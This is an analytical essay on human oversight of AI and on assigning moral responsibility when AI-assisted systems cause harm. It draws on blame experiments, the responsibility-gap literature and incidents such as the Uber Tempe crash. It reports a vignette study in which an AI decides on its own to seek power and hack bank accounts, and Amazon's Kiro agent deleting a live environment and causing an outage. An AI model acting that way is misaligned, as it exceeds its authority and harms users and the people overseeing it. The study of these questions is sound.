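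A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the tests had failed, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11, though only six people were in that group. In medicine, an error can instead reduce trust too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a mistake, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

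Programmers almost always have causal power, since they can refuse a command or rewrite the code, but they lack knowledge. How far this is their own fault depends on the task. Programmers fixed the defect in the billing task 75% of the time, so someone who missed it did worse than most. They fixed the defect in another task only 8% of the time, so hardly anyone could be blamed for missing it. Almost everyone also misses a dangerous command after 50 harmless requests, so the fault lies mainly with whoever designed a safeguard that depends on reading them all. Users who turn off the requests make a more deliberate choice, but they can reasonably say that the requests weren't protecting them much.

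### From the laboratory to real work

Laboratory tasks cannot show how often these failures happen at work. Experimenters need many errors in a short session, so they make the AI wrong in 30% or even 50% of cases. Errors in real use are usually rarer, which gives people fewer chances to make mistakes but also less reason to stay alert. Participants know that no patient will suffer, and may take less care than they would on a ward. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* points out that doctors in practice also have more information, including a patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease, and seldom have only two actions to choose from. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics.

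Large field studies fill part of this gap. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI. So any automation bias among the radiologists did not cancel the benefit. But the trial cannot be used to determine what a particular radiologist should have noticed on a particular scan.

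Some failures are visible only in data from actual use. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the company Epic to warn doctors of sepsis. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Even an attentive doctor can't work out either figure from seeing one alert at a time. The hospitals and Epic had the records to calculate both, and could have done so before anyone relied on the alerts.

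## How people assign blame when a human had a means of control

An investigator can use performance figures like these to check whether an operator did worse than most people would have. Jurors, colleagues and operators themselves usually judge without them. Researchers study these judgments by describing or simulating an accident, changing one detail and comparing the ratings of responsibility.

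### A drone that crashes whatever the operator does

For *Don't blame me*, Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flight videos. When the drone met a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, a signal sounded, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI filter left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

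People with only one action available felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt that they knew less about the crash and had done less to cause it. Having two, four or six actions made no difference to how responsible people felt. The one-action group also decided fastest and most accurately, since the filter had already selected the answer. People with two or four actions were no more accurate than those with six, probably because the filter removed options that they would have avoided anyway.

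The filter made the drone safer only when it left the operator nothing to decide, and that was when operators felt least responsible. This is a dilemma for anyone who employs an overseer both to prevent accidents and to answer for them. Faas and colleagues suggest removing ineffective options while keeping a meaningful choice, but this did not improve accuracy in their experiment. They also warn that designers might keep a second option only for show.

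The last round suggests that such a trick could work. None of the six actions could have saved the drone, so people with six actions had no more causal power over that crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible for it. The appearance of a choice may have been enough, although Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. Alternatively, people with several actions may have been thinking of crashes in earlier rounds, which they could have caused by choosing badly.

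The participants were not experts, no real drone was at risk, and the filter made no mistakes until the last round. The questionnaire left out the company that would operate the drone. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not depend on the number of actions. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed between the groups with one and six actions, although the paper's abstract reports no change. The experiment therefore does not establish that people who felt less responsible held anyone else more responsible.

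### A nurse who approves, supervises or is absent

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments on how outsiders judge an operator. In both, an AI triage system called Astra wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

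The first experiment, with 260 people, varied only the nurse's role. The nurse either had to authorise each decision, intervened only when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Each party's rating was nearly the same in the first two versions. Removing the nurse's control changed the nurse's rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and the ratings of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. Presumably the nurse's rating fell and the other two rose. Astra's rating was effectively the same in all three versions.

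Like Douer and Meyer's model, these ratings seem to leave out time. Participants apparently did not allow for the possibility that a supervising nurse may be with another patient when the system makes its mistake.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met two conditions for "meaningful human control", a philosophical standard. The system had to respond reliably to the reasons the people involved would consider decisive, and at least one person had to understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The researchers call this effect pronounced, but it explained only about 2–3% of the variation in responsibility ratings.

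Participants judged the nurse just as severely when nobody understood the system, even though not understanding it would normally give the nurse a better excuse.

### Drivers who share control with a car

Earlier research on cars found that people sometimes blame a human more than the machine sharing control. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave participants stories in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the backup, whether human or machine. When the main driver made the mistake and the backup failed to correct it, they blamed the machine less than the human.

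The machine's rating also depended on its partner. For the same mistake, a machine received 57 points out of 100 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine. But the difference between humans and machines disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Astra's rating, by contrast, did not fall when a nurse was involved. The results may differ because Awad and colleagues combined the ratings of the car and its maker, while participants in the triage experiments rated the system and its designers separately.

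A human backup who fails to act may not have been able to act in time. Niek Beckers (not the Beckers who devised CNESS), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take this into account when they assign blame, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Each of 250 participants read one of five versions of a crash in which a car suddenly asks the driver to take over and the driver fails to. The driver had been watching the road, had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news, or had been daydreaming for a shorter or longer time.

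Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame those drivers less or the maker more. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points below the driver and the maker about 56 points below. They also judged a driver who had chosen a distraction no more harshly than one whose mind had wandered.

Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to avoid the crash. This is too lenient on a driver who was reading the news, because choosing to read caused the inability to avoid the crash. The argument is more convincing for a driver who was daydreaming, since attention fades even in people who are trying to concentrate. It is therefore easier to defend the participants for blaming drivers in general than for failing to distinguish between these two.

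But the question asked about "responsibility" broadly, so some participants may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job. An earlier paper, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 people, using real cases from Florida. Participants judged a human or an AI that had either advised a judge or made the decision itself. They blamed humans and AIs to a similar degree, and saw them as causing the outcome to a similar degree. But they agreed more strongly that the human had the task, the authority, the necessary skills and an obligation to oversee the outcome. A high rating for responsibility can therefore reflect someone's role rather than blame. The study does not show how people judge a human who could have overruled an AI, because participants rated the adviser and not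 the judge who followed the advice.

### Why people look past the machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people hold the human responsible because they think the machine lacks autonomy. Across four studies, about 1,800 participants were given a story in which a bank employee processed loans with either another human or an AI. Something then went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and participants were not told which of the two had caused it. They gave the employee 7 to 14 more points out of 100 for responsibility when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being the employee, which is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame.

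Beliefs about the AI's autonomy helped to explain this difference, but beliefs about whether it had a mind did not. Participants may have assumed that a machine works within limits set by others, so any real discretion must have belonged to the employee. The same assumption could also explain how people judged the nurse and the drivers, because someone who has to approve a decision or who sits at a steering wheel looks like the person who could have acted differently.

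Carro and Lagnado tested the role of autonomy more directly in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In every version of their story, a human or an AI hacks bank accounts. The table gives the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
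| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek power and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI more than the human only when the AI had chosen the crime. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. An AI that hacked on orders received 47 points and a human who did the same received 87, probably because participants thought the human could have refused.

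Ratings of causation and foreseeability mostly followed the same pattern. When the human ordered the hacking, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI (82 against 62), but they thought removing either one would have made the crime about equally unlikely. So their causal ratings were more than but-for judgements. They seem to have included some of the blame that an investigator would want to assess only after establishing causation.

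Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had skipped the security tests, and a user who asked for money and left the AI unsupervised. Participants gave the user lower ratings than in the version without a developer, even though they could now also criticize the user for leaving the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings hardly changed. People thus seem to shift blame away from an operator more readily when another human is at fault than when a machine is.

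### Radiologists before mock juries

How people assign blame can decide lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the patient sued. About 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and 73% when the AI had found it. In a second case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that an AI had detected, and 79% sided with the plaintiff, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

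Jurors have some reason to be harsher on a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning, because the warning was information the radiologist could have used. How much harsher they should be depends on how often the AI raises false alarms, and jurors who hear only about the one correct alarm cannot take that into account. When the researchers told jurors about the AI's error rates, fewer sided with the patient. For instance, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third.

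The verdict also depended on whether the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI. In the experiment in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged the case in which the AI had found the bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, 75% sided with the patient, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

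Reading the scan alone first is evidence of care, but the face-matching experiment suggested that it does not necessarily prevent errors. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading because it protects doctors in court, even if it does not help them find more bleeding. Bettelheim also questions whether doctors have time for double reading.

Following the AI can protect a doctor too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 Americans to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants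 read about a woman with ovarian cancer who receives either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy.

The most informative comparison is between two doctors who gave the same unusual dose. Americans rated the decision 5.2 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended that dose, and 4.7 when the doctor had rejected the AI's advice to give the standard one. German physicians gave 6.1 and 5.3. German laypeople gave 4.8 and 4.7, which is no real difference. The Americans and the physicians may have been right to rate the decisions differently, since an AI's advice can be some evidence for a treatment. But a doctor who expects such judgements has a reason to follow advice that seems wrong.

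Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36% gave some of it to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again, without telling them anything new about what the user or the victim had done. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts, the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed the system.

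### What ratings of blame are evidence of

People put substantial blame on nurses, drivers and radiologists who had a means of control and failed to prevent the harm. When an AI robbed a bank after a user asked it for money, they blamed the user less than the AI. The user had not told the AI to do anything illegal, and the original story described no point at which the user could have intervened. People may therefore be reacting to a missed chance to prevent harm, even a doubtful one, and not simply preferring to blame humans.

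Bettelheim quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins University who say that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They note that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. These ratings show whom people blame, but they cannot show that the blame is undue. To show that, we need to know whether the operator had enough time, power and information, and we need a reason to think these matter.

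Agreement among participants also doesn't show that the blame is deserved. In another version of the story, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user who had only asked for money 28 points of blame in this version and 50 in the original, although the user had done exactly the same thing in both. What a person deserves cannot depend on how many parts of the machine a story mentions.

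Philosophers nevertheless rely on ordinary judgements when they discuss cases such as Alessandra and her dog. If people still blamed daydreaming drivers after learning how attention fades, that would be some evidence against a strict control condition, and much stronger evidence than a first reaction to a short story. The mock jurors' verdicts changed when they learned the AI's error rates, so judgements that people keep after hearing the relevant facts deserve more weight.

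The ratings are more useful for predicting what will happen to operators. A hospital that makes a nurse approve every triage decision can expect people to blame the nurse for the system's mistakes, and the nurse may also feel guilty. If the hospital knows the nurse has no time to check the decisions, it exposes the nurse to blame without giving patients real protection.

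## Who is responsible when the operator lacks control or knowledge

If it is unfair to blame a nurse who had no time to check a machine's decisions, the blame may belong to someone else or to nobody. Suppose a system in an intensive care unit controls patients' sedation and keeps learning from the people it treats. One night it gives a woman a large dose within seconds, and her heart stops. The nurse had a working stop button, but the drug reached the woman's blood before anyone could have pressed it. The maker had tested the system carefully, but the dose resulted from a pattern the system learned on this ward months after delivery, which nobody at the company could have predicted. Neither seems to be to blame for the death, because the nurse lacked control and the maker lacked knowledge.

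### Matthias's argument

The philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave this problem its name. In a responsibility gap, harm calls for someone to answer, but nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility. The argument has five premises:

- People are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between suitable alternatives.
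- An ordinary machine's manual passes control from the maker to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if the machine behaves as described, and the maker if it does not.
- A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so its maker cannot predict or check everything it will do.
- Often nobody can supervise it either, because it has more information than a human, works too fast, or serves places that have no expert.
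- Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

A candle illustrates the second premise. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. For the third, Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes that better programming could not have prevented. If all five premises hold, nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be responsible for them, and society cannot avoid the problem by giving up the machines.

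The third premise supports less than Matthias needs. A maker who cannot predict a particular error may still know how often errors occur. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that the machine will work, but awareness of a significant risk can be enough for blame. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers, but calls this "a different point". A similar failure to warn would probably be relevant to who is responsible for the harm to the patient. The fifth premise is doubtful for the sedation system, whose maker could have switched off its learning before delivery.

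A responsibility gap requires more than the absence of someone to blame, as another of Matthias's examples shows. A technician on Earth steers a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. A death in hospital seems different because the family can demand an explanation. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, so it is partly a problem of power.

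### Answering without being to blame

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. Giubilini (2025) reports two of his reasons in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*. First, people who use an opaque system help to cause the outcome, and they should consider its opacity beforehand. Second, human decisions can be opaque too. A doctor with an unconscious bias may not know why they made a diagnosis, but others still expect them to answer for it. Bleher and Braun add a comparison with pets, whose owners answer for damage they could not have foreseen or directly controlled.

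The comparison with pets shows that people can owe compensation or an explanation for something they did not control, but not that they are to blame for it. A pet owner can pay for a neighbour's torn trousers without having done anything wrong. Giubilini concludes that AI leaves no responsibility gap in medicine only if a doctor's responsibility means having to answer for harm, whether or not the doctor deserves blame.

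Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, reject the comparison with human opacity because each member of a medical team can in principle explain their contribution, and the others can question or overrule it. With an opaque system, nobody can reconstruct a central part of the decision. The difference is real, but a colleague's explanation of a hunch may not give the true reason for it either.

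Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. On this account, a person is "strictly answerable" for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener models this on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. He owes the family an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. By contrast, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no such answer, because people have no general obligation to guard against breaking vases.

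Kiener applies this to a driverless car that skids in fog. Carol's software speeds the car up because it wrongly classifies a brief gap in the fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so Carol and Dan are both answerable, as are any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance" and sees a dilemma in it, because victims cannot demand answers from everyone, but singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

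In the sedation case, the engineers, the managers who bought the system and the doctor who chose it for this patient are all answerable. The nurse was closest to the events but may not be answerable. Kiener leaves omissions aside, but if the nurse only watched, pressing the button would have changed nothing, so their inaction was not a but-for cause of the death.

The dilemma is less severe than Kiener suggests. Kiener allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that victims may reasonably approach them first, which gives an investigator a fair place to start. Kiener also suggests that someone can volunteer to answer, and that others can then hold the volunteer answerable without injustice. That could work well if a company volunteers, but a company could also press a junior employee to volunteer.

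One objection is that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent, and that it is unclear why anyone would need blame once people reliably answer for harm. If their answers reveal a fault, blame can follow. This reply is persuasive because blame is then missing only where nobody did wrong, and a grieving family's wish to blame someone does not make anyone deserve it.

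### When everyone expects someone else to act

Bleher and Braun hold that diffused responsibility becomes a gap only when people manage it badly. Suppose the hospital and the maker each assume that the other is watching for changes in the sedation system's behaviour. Either could have found the dangerous pattern by comparing recent doses with those from the first month, but neither looked. This failure resembles the bystander effect, in which each witness to an emergency leaves it to the others to help.

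Good management could have prevented this by assigning one team to compare the doses. Giubilini discusses a proposal by Benjamin Lang and colleagues that developers and clinicians jointly accept responsibility for what an opaque system does. People who share responsibility still need to divide the tasks, or the same misunderstanding can happen again.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, distinguishes cases where responsibility is hard to divide among several people from true responsibility gaps, where even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible. The capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge in 1987, which killed nearly 200 people, was a case of the first kind. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not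 watertight. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed.

Many apparent responsibility gaps in AI cases are probably like the one in the ferry case. But diffusion does not explain every version of the sedation case. If the system learned the fatal pattern an hour before the patient's death, a monthly comparison of doses would have missed it, however well the hospital and the maker had divided their duties.

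### Gaps in control

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. On this view, the real problem is risk. Makers should build autonomous machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable, and a machine that falls short has a "control gap". *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) says that such a gap exists when an agent's actual causal control falls out of line with the moral control that it ought to possess or imitate.

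Suppose careful manual sedation seriously harms 2 patients in 10,000. If the system harms 1 in 10,000, the hospital has a good reason to use it, and perhaps no one is to blame for the woman's death. If the system harms 6 in 10,000, it has a control gap, regardless of who is to blame. Regulators can look for a control gap before anyone dies, so the concept is more useful for prevention than a search for someone to blame.

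Knowing that the risk was too high is less useful to the family afterwards, because it does not show whether the engineers hid the risk, the managers ignored it or the regulator never asked about it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two ideas, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction makes sense because better records can reveal who was responsible without making the machine any safer.

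### Meaningful human control and the stop button

A more detailed account of the control that people should have comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed theory of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions, similar to those in the triage experiments:

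- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person in its design or use who understands both the system and their own role in its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were present. A weapon that tracks this reason detects whether children are present and holds fire if they are. A weapon that spares children only because its camera failed does not track the reason, even though the result is the same.

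The tracking and tracing conditions extend Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control by treating the machine as part of the mechanism that produces a person's actions. To explain tracing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the machine to a coin. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must answer for the result and cannot blame the coin.

A working stop button is not enough to meet either condition. The sedation system had one, but its dosing did not respond to the most important reason on the ward, that such a dose could kill. A button also does not give anyone an understanding of the system, and neither does pressing one whenever a light comes on, as the person in Douer and Meyer's isolated room does.

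A stop button is not necessary either. A car's airbag inflates too fast for anyone to stop it. It can still meet both conditions, because it inflates in a serious crash but not when the car hits a pothole, and its engineers understand how it works and know that they answer for it.

A stop button can still help a system meet the tracking condition, because the operator is part of the system. If the machine had given the same dose over ten minutes while a display showed the patient's falling blood pressure, the nurse could have stopped it. The nurse and the machine together would have responded to a reason that the machine alone did not. A stop button is therefore necessary when the machine cannot respond to an important reason by itself and a person can do so in time.

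The same test helps with a dispute about weapons. Peter Asaro argues that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures is enough. Planning may be enough for an attack on a ship far out at sea. But in a city, a school bus can arrive after the planners have finished, so either the weapon has to recognise it or someone has to be able to call off the attack.

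Omeljančiuk and colleagues apply meaningful human control to medicine. They hold that a clinician must interpret what a system's output means for a particular patient. Two of their five requirements are that clinicians can overrule any recommendation and that nobody forces them to follow an automated pathway. They also argue that a tool's greater accuracy creates a duty to consult it but not to defer to it. These requirements would protect a doctor choosing a treatment at the tumour board, but they would not have helped the nurse, because the fatal dose took only seconds. People have to exercise meaningful control over such a fast system earlier, when they decide which patients it may treat and how much it may give.

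Even a system that meets both the tracking and tracing conditions can cause harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such a system need only track reasons reliably enough for its purpose, and that it may carry out an evil commander's wishes. Tracing then leads to a person who can answer for the harm, but whether that person is to blame depends on what they chose and why.

### The nearest person as a crumple zone

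A hospital might try to satisfy the tracing condition by naming the nurse as the person in control. This would fail unless the nurse understood the system, but it could still lead people to blame the nurse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system's maker.

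*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) argues that software companies make clinicians appear solely responsible for errors by insisting that their systems only inform decisions. But the companies also sell these systems on the ground that they can draw conclusions that clinicians cannot. A clinician can then be blamed for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice, without any way to tell whether the advice is correct.

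Some operators who get the blame do share responsibility, and so are not crumple zones. Smith and colleagues discuss an experimental system that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Nobody used the system on patients. If a hospital had used it, and a doctor had sent an asthmatic patient home because of its prediction, the doctor would have shared responsibility with the company, because doctors should know that such patients need intensive treatment.

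Adding a control function creates a crumple zone when it adds more to the operator's duties than to their ability to fulfill them. Suppose the hospital responds to the death by making nurses approve every large dose. The screen shows the dose but not the patient's blood pressure, and nurses have a few seconds to decide. They catch 2 of every 100 dangerous doses. Patients are slightly safer, but nurses are now on record as having approved the other 98. If the screen also showed the blood pressure and the system waited two minutes, nurses might catch 90. It would then be fair to blame them for any of the remaining 10 they missed through carelessness, but not for those a careful nurse would also have missed.

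Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that many required reviews of AI agents' actions shield companies from liability without making anyone safer. They hold that the operator needs three things for a real override, namely the reasons for a proposed action, enough time to assess them, and system-enforced authority to refuse it.

The main example is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a defect in a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. It deleted the live environment and rebuilt it, and the service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, but not when the agent did.

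Nobody could have intervened once the deletion began, but narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, as Medsker and Virmani imply by recommending them. They see the engineer as a crumple zone, but they go too far when they describe the outage as a failure that no human could have prevented. Whether Amazon's explanation was fair depends on who set the permissions, who knew that the agent would inherit them, and who left the agent out of the approval rule.

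A weak control can still be worth keeping. The hospital's approval step saves two patients in every 100. The hospital could keep the step as an extra chance to catch errors, and give the engineers who set the dose limits the main duty of preventing them.

Soldiers can also become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. Devitt (2022) calls good soldiers "cooked apples" when their superiors put them in situations where they cannot decide well. Devitt applies the usual conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, to soldiers who kill civilians. An officer who has seconds to confirm targets from a software-generated list may meet neither condition.

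Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that result from an army's rules, procedures and training. Crawford argues that armies often call the second kind accidents or blame them on a few bad soldiers. If software keeps misidentifying civilians in the same way, the people who chose it and wrote the rules for its use are more responsible than each officer who confirmed a target.

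### Deploying a system that nobody can fully predict

Smith and colleagues call the outputs of a system that keeps learning "foreseeably unforeseeable". They argue that a company that releases such a system creates a foreseeable risk and shares responsibility for that risk with the clinicians who use the system.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends a similar view with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car at that moment, but knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. Likewise, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon may not know when or where it will make a mistake, but knows it could kill civilians. The chapter concludes that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible if the harm occurs, even if they could no longer prevent it.

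This answers Matthias's claim that losing control over a machine removes responsibility for what it does, but it does not show that deploying the machine was wrong. Williams's lorry driver also knew that driving can kill children, and he did nothing wrong. The risk he took was smaller than the one taken by the driver with epilepsy, and harder to avoid. Whether it was wrong to deploy an unpredictable system likewise depends on how large the risk was, how easily it could have been avoided, and what good the system does.

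The maker may not know how large the risk is. Suppose it tested the sedation system on 1,000 patients and seriously harmed none of them. If the true rate of serious harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The test can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 30 in 10,000. To show that the system is safer than manual sedation, which harms 2 in 10,000, the maker would need to test about 15,000 patients with no serious harm. Even that result would apply only to the system as tested, before it learned anything new on the ward.

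A maker that advertises the system as safer on the evidence of 1,000 patients is therefore at fault, even though it could not have predicted the fatal dose. Releasing the system gradually, with close monitoring, might still be right, since nobody can gather much more evidence without using it.

Many precautions also work even when no one can predict what the system will learn. A limit on how much of the drug it can give per minute would have saved the patient, whatever learned pattern led to the dose. The makers knew that too much sedative can stop a person's heart. If they left out such a limit without a good medical reason, they are to blame for the death, and there is no responsibility gap.

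Responsibility also depends on how freely someone chose to take the risk. The 2025 chapter names the user, such as a commander or the occupant of a driverless car, as the most obvious culprit. This is too harsh on users who have little choice or information. Smith and colleagues point out that a clinician may be under pressure from official guidance, the hospital, an insurer and the patient to use a system, while nobody forces the company to sell it. A commander whose superiors bought a weapon and ordered its use is in a similar position to the clinician, unless the commander ignores signs that it is hitting civilians.

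The justification also has to be stronger for weapons than for sedation. A patient benefits from a system that is usually safer than manual care, and can sometimes refuse it. Civilians near a target usually don't benefit from the weapon and have no say in its use, so a commander cannot justify the risk to them solely on the grounds that the weapon protects soldiers.

Some harms will still be nobody's fault. Suppose the maker limited the dose, tested the system thoroughly and released it slowly, but a patient died in a way that no competent engineer or doctor had thought possible. The 2025 chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when consequences are unforeseeable, but argues that this need not be a moral disaster. Engineers can prevent a repetition without punishing anyone, and a funeral can honour the dead. The maker and the hospital would still owe the family an explanation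 of why the patient died.

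## How investigators, courts and laws have applied control and knowledge

When someone dies, investigators and courts have to decide who had control and who knew of the danger, often from incomplete or disputed evidence. Three events show how they have done this: a fatal crash in Arizona, a verdict in Florida, and a set of security tests that reached real computers.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

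On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

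The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
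| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
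| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gently.

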